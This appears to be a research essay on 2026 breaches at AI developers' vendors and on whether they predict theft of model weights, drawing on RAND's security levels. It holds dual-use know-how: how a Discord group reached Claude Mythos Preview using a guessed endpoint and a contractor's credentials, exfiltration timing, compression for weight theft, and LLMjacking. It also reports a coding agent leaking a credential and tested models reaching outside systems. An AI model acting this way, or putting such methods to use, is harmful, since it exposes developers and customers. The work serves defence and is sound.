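Even if a contract classes a name, an employer and an account number as low-risk data, an attacker could quote all three in a convincing email that mentions the Mixpanel breach and asks the reader to replace an API key. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by sending Mixpanel a random number for each user instead of a name and email address, since counting clicks requires neither.

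Some of the evidence for the third proposition is weaker. On December 19 OpenAI corrected its notice to say that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users. Chen and Anwar take this as a sign that OpenAI was still working out the extent of the breach three weeks after announcing it. OpenAI says it had notified those users along with everyone else and was only clarifying the description. If so, the correction is evidence of a badly worded first notice rather than of a vendor slow to supply evidence. The 16-day wait for the data is better evidence that OpenAI depended on its vendor, though Okta had waited about two months for its vendor's full report. Chen and Anwar acknowledge that one case can illustrate the propositions but not test them.

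### Mercor, spring 2026

Mercor recruits people to produce and check training data for AI developers. It works with several leading developers, so it may learn things about each one that the others would like to know.

In the spring of 2026, attackers reached Mercor through a software library containing malicious code. A library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. If an attacker adds malicious code to a new version, every company that installs the update runs that code with whatever access its own programs have. The attacker does not have to deceive anyone at the company or steal a password first. As with Kaseya's software, one weak product can expose many companies at once.

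Hackers claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, but the figure is disputed. Even if it were right, the volume would be a poor measure of the damage. Instructions for grading a model's answers might fit in one email, yet they would probably be more useful to a competing developer than terabytes of video recordings.

Meta paused its work with Mercor, and contract workers sued over the breach. The workers had reason to worry about their personal information, and Meta had reason to worry about its training methods. The pause does not establish that the attackers got those methods, because pausing is a sensible precaution before anyone knows what they took. No theft of model weights from Mercor seems to have been reported, and Mercor's workers could grade a model's answers without having a copy of the model.

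### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Within weeks of the Mercor breach, outsiders reportedly benefited from one exposed detail about the format of the online addresses that Anthropic used for its models.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the restricted release, called Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. They were supposed to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model.

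A handful of people in a private online forum began using Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later. Bloomberg's source, an anonymous person familiar with the matter, supplied screenshots and gave a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but Bloomberg's account of how the group got in rests mainly on the source's word.

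According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the forum is a channel on the chat service Discord. Its members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search public websites such as GitHub. One member had worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that work. The group guessed Mythos's address from the format of earlier addresses, which the Mercor breach had revealed.

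A guessed address only determines where a request goes, and the server still has to accept it. The contractor's access presumably made the server accept the group's request, though some headlines attribute the whole episode to the guess. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group used the contractor's credentials. If so, the account could probably open more models than the contractor's task required, much as Capital One's firewall could open more storage than it needed. The same anonymous person said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, which fits this explanation. A server that checked each account against a list of people approved for Mythos would have refused the request, even at the correct address.

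The contractor was an insider, because the group misused access that the contractor had legitimately been given. No account mentions a bribe, and the group's reported motive was curiosity. It is less clear whether the contractor still had the job. The Next Web describes the person as currently employed at the contracting company, while Bloomberg's wording, that they "have performed contract work", would also fit someone whose work had ended. If it had ended, the vendor or Anthropic may have failed to close an old account.

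The group reportedly used Mythos regularly for two weeks. Bloomberg's source said the group built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity questions so that Anthropic would not notice it. The source had an obvious reason to make the group seem harmless. Anthropic may be able to check the claim against its records of what the group typed.

The group could send text to the model and read its replies, but the weights stayed on the server, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone copied them. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, could therefore mislead readers who take "leaked" to mean that the weights left the server.

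Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Like Tata Consultancy Services' statement about its network, this could be accurate and still omit the main problem, because the group could use a restricted model without leaving the vendor's environment. VKTR reported during the investigation that Anthropic had not confirmed exactly how the group got in, whether their access had been cut off, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since answered those questions.

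David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He is right that wide access makes a leak likely. If 3,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it, about three will. But the reported leak came from an evaluation contractor, so choosing the launch partners more carefully might not have prevented it. Lindner also said China must already have the model if a random Discord group could get it. The episode suggests a government could have tried the same route, but is not evidence that one did.

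In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed a different kind of incident that also involved evaluation vendors, in which models being tested got into outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four such cases to tests built by one evaluation partner and connected to the internet through a misconfiguration. Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) reports that incidents at all three developers involved the same vendor.

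### Fireworks AI, October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the breached vendors were themselves AI companies. Fireworks AI provides inference, which means it runs models for more than 10,000 customers, on both its own and rented machines. Customers send text requests, called prompts, and Fireworks returns the model's answers, so customer data passes through Fireworks much as callers' records pass through an outsourced support desk.

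*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6 and attributed it to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. The group took account and billing information, along with credentials that programs use to connect to one another. On October 23 criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day they used that provider to reach the machines and run their own program. They gained access to invoices, internal data, datasets and what Fireworks called other AI-related data.

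Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, announced that the breaches had affected some of its customers. It had used Fireworks to run some of its AI features, including one that sorted customers' AI use into categories. Fireworks first notified Notion on November 2, and on November 6 added that the intruders might have accessed customer data. Notion disconnected Fireworks, deleted its data there and disabled the sorting feature.

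Notion was warned almost four weeks after the intrusion if the first one exposed its data, or ten days after if it was the second. In the second case, the security of what users typed into Notion depended on Notion, Fireworks, and a cloud provider that probably neither the users nor Notion had chosen.

It is unclear from Greig's report whether "AI-related data" included model weights. Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so copying those would do little harm. The theft of a model that a customer had privately adapted with its own data would be more serious.

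Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider series of attacks that Google's investigators call LLMjacking. The attackers steal credentials for a company's account with an AI provider, then use or resell the access while the company pays. Google reported fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Paige Thompson similarly used victims' cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, but earned only about $10,000.

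### Stolen prompts at hosting firms, July to November 2026

Dragos, an industrial security company, found several more breaches by planting credentials in prompts. From July to November 2026, it sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web link and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If someone later tried to use a key that Dragos had sent in only one request to one provider, Dragos knew which prompt they had read and that it had leaked somewhere along that request's path.

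Attackers had been stealing data from three hosting firms, starting with one in mid-July, and none of the firms knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the attacker copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before a model processed them, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived. Dragos thought the attacker had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too.

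Some of the stolen prompts were covered by a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which the provider promises not to store them. The setting does not protect against an intruder who copies a prompt while the provider is handling it.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on an online marketplace offered cheap access to models and recorded what customers sent. One seller, using a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them. A Chinese AI developer, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those whose settings forbade collection or storage. Software can open links automatically, so this alone does not prove that anyone read the prompts. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing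 and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The developer or someone with access to its data had evidently kept that prompt.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosting firms, responded on November 22. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three firms and withdrawn the Zero Data Retention label from 125 of the services it offered, some only as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter had not named the three firms by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and they may not be the three in which Dragos found attackers.

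The hosting firm Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) about an incident involving some of their prompts from June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports the company's explanation that its AI coding agent had put a credential in a public code repository. An intruder used the credential to download prompts that Together AI had saved for testing. In 2022, Lapsus$ had searched public code for credentials that human programmers had exposed in the same way.

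### Old routes and new losses

| Vendor | How outsiders got in | What they obtained | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | Probably a login stolen by deceptive text messages | Details of OpenAI's users | No sign that Mixpanel held any |
| Mercor | Poisoned software library | A disputed amount of data, reportedly including details of Anthropic's systems | No reported theft |
| Unnamed evaluation contractor | A worker's own permissions | Use of Mythos Preview | No reported theft |
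| Fireworks AI | First route unclear, second through a cloud provider | Credentials, billing records, datasets | Unclear |
| Together AI | Credential left in public code | Customers' prompts | No reported theft |

Two of the four routes through Rosa's account, deception and stolen credentials, appear in these incidents much as they did in the older cases. No published account describes a bribed worker or a deceived help desk. A former worker may have been involved only in the Mythos case, where it is unclear what job the contractor held. This is weak evidence that AI developers' vendors are safe from these methods, because bribed workers are hard to catch and TaskUs, whose agents sold Coinbase's records, also does support work for OpenAI. The poisoned library fits none of the four routes, because the attackers did not need a worker's mistake or login to begin.

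These breaches differ from the older cases more in what was lost than in how intruders gained access. After the Target breach, banks could cancel stolen card numbers and issue new ones. Anthropic can cancel a contractor's account, but it cannot recover anything the model has already produced. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, so two weeks of unauthorised use could matter even if the access then ended. A stolen training method is harder still to deal with, because its owner cannot make a competitor forget it, and its value falls only as methods improve or other developers discover it themselves.

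An employee might paste almost anything into a prompt, including a contract, a medical history or a program with a password in it. A customer that learns its prompts were stolen can change the password, but the other information stays exposed. A thief at a hosting firm can also collect prompts from many companies without breaking into any of them, the same advantage the Cloud Hopper intruders had at managed service providers. These incidents may not make theft of model weights more likely, because the vendors mostly had no need to hold a developer's secret weights.

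### What the companies have left out

The Mythos case became public because someone talked to a reporter, and the three hosting firms learned of their breaches from Dragos. Both episodes might otherwise have stayed unknown for months or longer. A vendor that loses only a training method, or lets someone use a restricted model, may have no duty to disclose it under American notification laws. Thefts of training methods are therefore probably underreported compared with thefts of customer lists.

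The disclosures also omit figures that would show how serious the breaches were. Fireworks said the first intrusion affected a "limited number of customer accounts", which could mean ten or several hundred at a company with more than 10,000 customers. Clients of Mixpanel and Fireworks gave some of the missing details in their own notices, because they had to tell customers what the vendor had held. Bloomberg withheld the name of the evaluation contractor for security reasons, so a developer that uses the same contractor may not know to check its own accounts. OpenRouter says that not all the affected hosting firms have posted notices.

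Dragos's experiment is some of the best evidence here because it did not depend on the companies' willingness to disclose breaches. But it gives only a minimum count, since a thief who reads a prompt and never uses the planted key goes undetected. Calculating a breach rate would also require knowing how many hosting firms Dragos tested and how heavily it tested each one.

OpenRouter is adapting the method to keep testing its providers. An AI developer could similarly give each vendor a document with a different false address for an unreleased model. A visit to one of those addresses would show which vendor's copy had leaked, and might expose a group like the one on Discord before it found the real model.

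## Whether these breaches predict theft of model weights

Nobody has publicly documented the theft of a developer's secret weights through a vendor, so anyone estimating the risk has to reason from thefts of other things. An attacker would have to compromise a vendor, get from there to a system that holds the weights, copy them out, and finish before anyone intervenes. The risk is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

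Suppose Fenwick, the company whose AI model drafts insurers' letters, has a 20% chance each year that an attacker compromises one of its vendors. An attacker who reaches the weights has a 50% chance of being able to copy them out and, if able, a 50% chance of finishing in time. If 10% of vendor compromises lead to the weights, Fenwick's risk of theft is 1 in 200 a year. If only 0.1% do, it is 1 in 20,000. That is a hundredfold difference, whereas doubling or halving the 20% estimate would only double or halve the risk, so the uncertainty about how often vendor compromises lead to the weights matters far more.

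Averaging success rates across very different attackers can also make the risk look much too small. Suppose one in 100 intruders at vendors is a government hacking team with a 50% chance of success at each of the last three steps, and the other 99 have no chance at all. Then one compromise in 800 ends in theft. Multiplying the average success rate of 0.5% across the three steps gives one in 8 million, which is wrong because an attacker who succeeds at one hard step is more likely than average to succeed at the next.

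### Evidence for each step

Most of the older cases are evidence about the first step, getting into a vendor. They show that attackers do this with stolen passwords, false stories and bribes, but not how often this happens per year at any kind of vendor.

Breaches at retailers provide some evidence on the second step. The intruders at Target and Home Depot started with a supplier's login and reached the tills, so an intruder with a narrow account can reach other systems in a poorly divided network. But a developer can keep its weights on far fewer machines than a retailer's tens of thousands of tills, which are in public places. In the most similar AI case, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, but no one has reported that they reached its weights.

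The older cases offer little evidence about the third step, because the thieves took files much smaller than model weights. The Target intruders sent out 11 gigabytes, and Lapsus$ released about 37 gigabytes of Microsoft's code. The Mercor breach would be an exception if the hackers took 4 terabytes as they claimed, but that figure is disputed.

The victims' response times are useful evidence for the last step, but only in combination with the size of the file.

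### How long the copying takes

A model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. A trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each occupies one byte. Transferring them over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

One photograph can capture a customer's record, but model weights are far too large for that. If a screen displayed 3,000 bytes of the weights at a time, an agent taking 200 photographs a day would need more than 4,500 years to copy them all. The methods that worked at Coinbase's vendor are therefore useless for stealing weights, unless the agent photographs a password that gives access to them.

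Some defenders would catch a thief within 22 hours, but others would not. Okta suspended the Sitel engineer's account 70 minutes after its first alert, when a thief would have taken about 5% of the file. Capita's software raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the computer, so a thief there would have finished a day and a half earlier.

The size of the weights matters much less on a faster connection, since copying a terabyte at 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. It also matters less if nobody is monitoring the network. Even at 1 megabit a second, the copying would take only about three months, and the Cloud Hopper intruders stayed in some networks for years. Someone with physical access may not need the network. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so a contractor who repairs servers could carry the weights out on one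 if he could read them unencrypted.

Thieves could also compress the weights before transferring them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression by 16 to 100 times could cut the time for a covert transfer from months to days. Their full tests used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the higher figure is less certain for the largest models. They also recommend hidden watermarks as an inexpensive way to trace a stolen copy, though this does not prevent theft.

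### RAND's threat model

The main threat model for weight theft comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 routes to the weights, grouped into nine categories. One category, supply chain attacks, includes attacks through vendors with access to a developer's information. Another, human intelligence, includes bribery, extortion and sending a spy to apply for a job. The experts rated how feasible each route was, from 1 to 5, for five classes of attacker.

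RAND then described five security levels, each meant to stop one more class of attacker and each including the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some measures that affect outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, a second login factor |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Hardware keys for sensitive access, reviews of vendors' security |
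| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, supply-chain security to match the developer's own |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when in production use |

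In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It excluded insiders from the threats that SL2 covers, although it called them one of the biggest risks at that level.

RAND's evidence for the vendor routes includes some of the same breaches, and it overstates two of them. RAND says the Target thieves got in through the chain's HVAC system, but they used a login that an HVAC contractor had for billing and project paperwork. RAND also says Lapsus$ gained access to 366 companies through Okta, which was an early upper estimate that Okta later cut to two.

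A third case supports RAND's view better. Hackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to enter the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency. The breach affected tens of millions of records from security clearance forms. It resembles the theft that AI developers worry about, because the hackers were probably working for a foreign government and wanted the information itself rather than money.

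The experts gave their feasibility scores for an average technology company with SL1 defences, so a high score does not mean that the route would work against a developer at SL3. An attack counted as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several harder steps remained. The experts disagreed more about supply chain attacks and human intelligence than about ordinary hacking, so the scores are least reliable for the routes that involve vendors' staff.

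They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the first group is right, almost no vendor employees should have access.

Experts also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Some called this an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, and others thought it ineffective and harmful. Each view has some support, depending on how much text a server sends. A reply of 1,000 words takes about 6 kilobytes, so a terabyte equals roughly 170 million replies. A server for a few researchers would never need to send that much, but a popular public service might do so routinely, and a limit low enough to stop a thief could also cut off its customers.

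### From weights to training methods

In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain these insights and defines five more security levels. It recommends compartmentalisation, giving each person and system only part of the knowledge so that one leak reveals less. Formal controls on insiders and assurance about suppliers begin at the third level, according to its summary.

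Training methods differ from weights mostly in size. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a training method may appear in code, chat messages and documents, and several people will remember it. Someone can pass on an important idea in a short conversation or learn it by glancing at a screen. The experts in the new study rated human intelligence routes as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs.

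Vendor breaches are therefore a better guide to the theft of training methods than to the theft of weights. A support agent with a phone could photograph a page of grading instructions as easily as a customer's account balance. Training methods can also be very valuable. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor that stole a year's worth of improvements could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power.

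### What developers promise

In their published safety frameworks, AI developers specify which attackers they intend to keep away from their model weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some commit to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others have made no public security commitments.

A developer's promise to protect against insiders may not cover outsourced staff. RAND gives company employees as its example of an insider and lists vendors among the supply chain routes. A developer could therefore monitor its own engineers closely, claim to be protected against insiders, and still know little about the contractors who administer its servers. CISA's definition of an insider includes those contractors, so a framework needs to specify which definition it uses.

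Developers can also avoid giving vendors the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* includes a statement about letting third parties use the most capable models only through a programming interface. The statement is apparently from OpenAI, because it calls Microsoft its technology partner. Through such an interface, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers without having the weights. This approach seems to have worked in the Mythos case.

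### Why the breaches might predict weight theft

AI developers rely on many of the same vendors and login systems as the companies in the older cases. OpenAI's list of sub-processors, for example, includes both TaskUs and Okta. The most worrying precedent is probably the help desk tricked into resetting a login, because a caller who does this to an engineer's account gains the engineer's access rather than only the vendor's. If that engineer can read the weights, the attacker can reach them after a single phone call.

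Some vendors also run the machines that hold the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they answer requests, notes that models run across rented AI chips and shared data centres. A large cloud company is probably harder to break into than a call centre, but an attacker who got in could have fewer steps left to reach the weights.

Spies have a reason to steal model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that a country could use stolen weights to erase years of a rival's technological advantage, and that thieves could remove a model's safeguards. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. In Cloud Hopper, hackers whom US prosecutors linked to Chinese intelligence spent years stealing companies' secrets through service providers. A criminal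 with no use for weights could also break into a vendor and sell the access to a government, although none of the criminal cases here includes such a sale.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only modest reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Someone who had put the chance of a theft at 50%, and expected one theft in five to become public, should lower that estimate only to about 44% after hearing of none. RAND's national security experts said most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, so one in five may be too high.

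Model weights have leaked before. RAND counts at least one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Because both companies had already given the file to outsiders, the leakers could skip the hardest steps of a theft. The leaks are good evidence that a developer loses control of its weights once an outside organisation has a copy, though they reveal little about the risk of theft from a guarded server.

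### Why they might not

Most of the thieves in the older cases wanted something they could turn into money quickly. Card numbers sell within days, and knowing a customer's balance helps a phone scammer steal their cryptocurrency the same day. The market for stolen weights may be small, because a buyer would need expensive hardware to run them and could download a weaker model for free.

Extortion weakens this argument. Lapsus$ did not need a buyer for source code because it could threaten to publish the code, and a gang could make the same threat with weights. The developer might pay more than any buyer, since publication would let every competitor run its model. Ransom demands are already common, so criminals would not need a new business model to profit from weights.

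A stronger argument is that few vendor workers can reach the weights, because their jobs require other data, such as billing records for support agents and text examples for data labellers. RAND notes that even most people who work with the weights do not need permission to read the whole file. These limits on access make the second step less likely, and that step affects the estimate most.

But Fazio had no reason to reach Target's tills either, so the argument holds only if a developer has separated its weights from the systems vendors use. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own account of whether it has.

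The older breaches are good evidence that attackers will keep getting into AI developers' vendors, but weak evidence that breaking into a support or analytics firm will let them steal the weights. The risk of theft is probably concentrated among the companies that host the models, the contractors who administer login systems, and any customer or partner that receives its own copy of the weights. A count of all vendor breaches also includes hundreds of firms that could never have reached the weights.

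### Are employees a better guide?

Two recent criminal cases involve employees of AI developers who were accused of going after the developers' own secrets.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming technology chief of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the documents to his own computer. The department says they described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, but it does not mention model weights.

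A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

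On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His sentence is much shorter than the 46 months that another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received for stealing technology used to detect missile launches. The US Department of Justice said Gong had transferred more than 3,600 files. Gong stole military secrets, so the comparison is a poor guide to how courts would treat stolen weights.

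The second case is still only an allegation. On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and, by OpenAI's estimate, installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 with intercepting conversations or attempting to, not with stealing weights. Security footage showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder's contents were encrypted.

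*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls might well have limited Ding, who copied documents from Google's network. They would have been less effective against a recorder in a meeting room, which a search for unauthorised devices is more likely to find. A cleaner could also plant a recorder. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and installed devices that recorded what staff typed.

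Thefts by employees are a better guide than breaches through vendors' workers to what thieves want from an AI developer, and some employees have far more access than those workers. Ding's case is also relevant to the last step, getting the data out, because he spent about a year uploading documents. A slow transfer of weights could finish in that time, although a steady stream of data might be more noticeable than occasional documents.

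However, neither case shows that an employee could get the weights out. Both involve information small enough to carry away in documents or conversation, which is more like the theft of training methods than of weights. Two prosecutions are also too few to compare with the hundreds of vendor breaches on record, and developers may find it easier to watch their own offices than a contractor's. The distinction between employees and vendors also partly disappears when an attacker takes over an employee's account through an outsourced help desk.

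### What would change the estimate

The disagreement depends most on how many outsiders can reach a system that reads the weights. A developer could publish that number, or let an auditor check it, without revealing who the people are. The case that breaches at support, analytics and data firms predict weight theft would be much weaker if the number were zero for those firms, and much stronger if auditors kept finding forgotten administrator accounts.

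A test could measure the last three steps together. Fenwick could give hired hackers a support agent's ordinary login and ask them to find and copy out a dummy file as large as Fenwick's real weights. If they never got beyond the support tools, that would be evidence that those tools are well separated from the weights. If they reached the file, the time they took to copy it and the time staff took to respond could replace two guesses in the calculation. RAND already recommends trial thefts of weights at SL4, but trials that started from a vendor's account would be more relevant here.

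People also disagree about whether criminals have any use for stolen model weights. A gang could show that they do by demanding a ransom for a developer's weights and proving that it had them. If gangs broke into hosting firms for several years and left secret weights alone, that would be evidence of a lack of interest, provided that investigators could tell what the gangs had been able to reach.

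A developer's watermark in someone else's model would be strong evidence that a copy had leaked. Theft by a government would be harder to detect if the government ran the model only on its own machines, because outsiders might never be able to check for the watermark. Investigators could use the watermark to learn whether the file came from a vendor, an employee or the developer's own servers only if it differed between copies.
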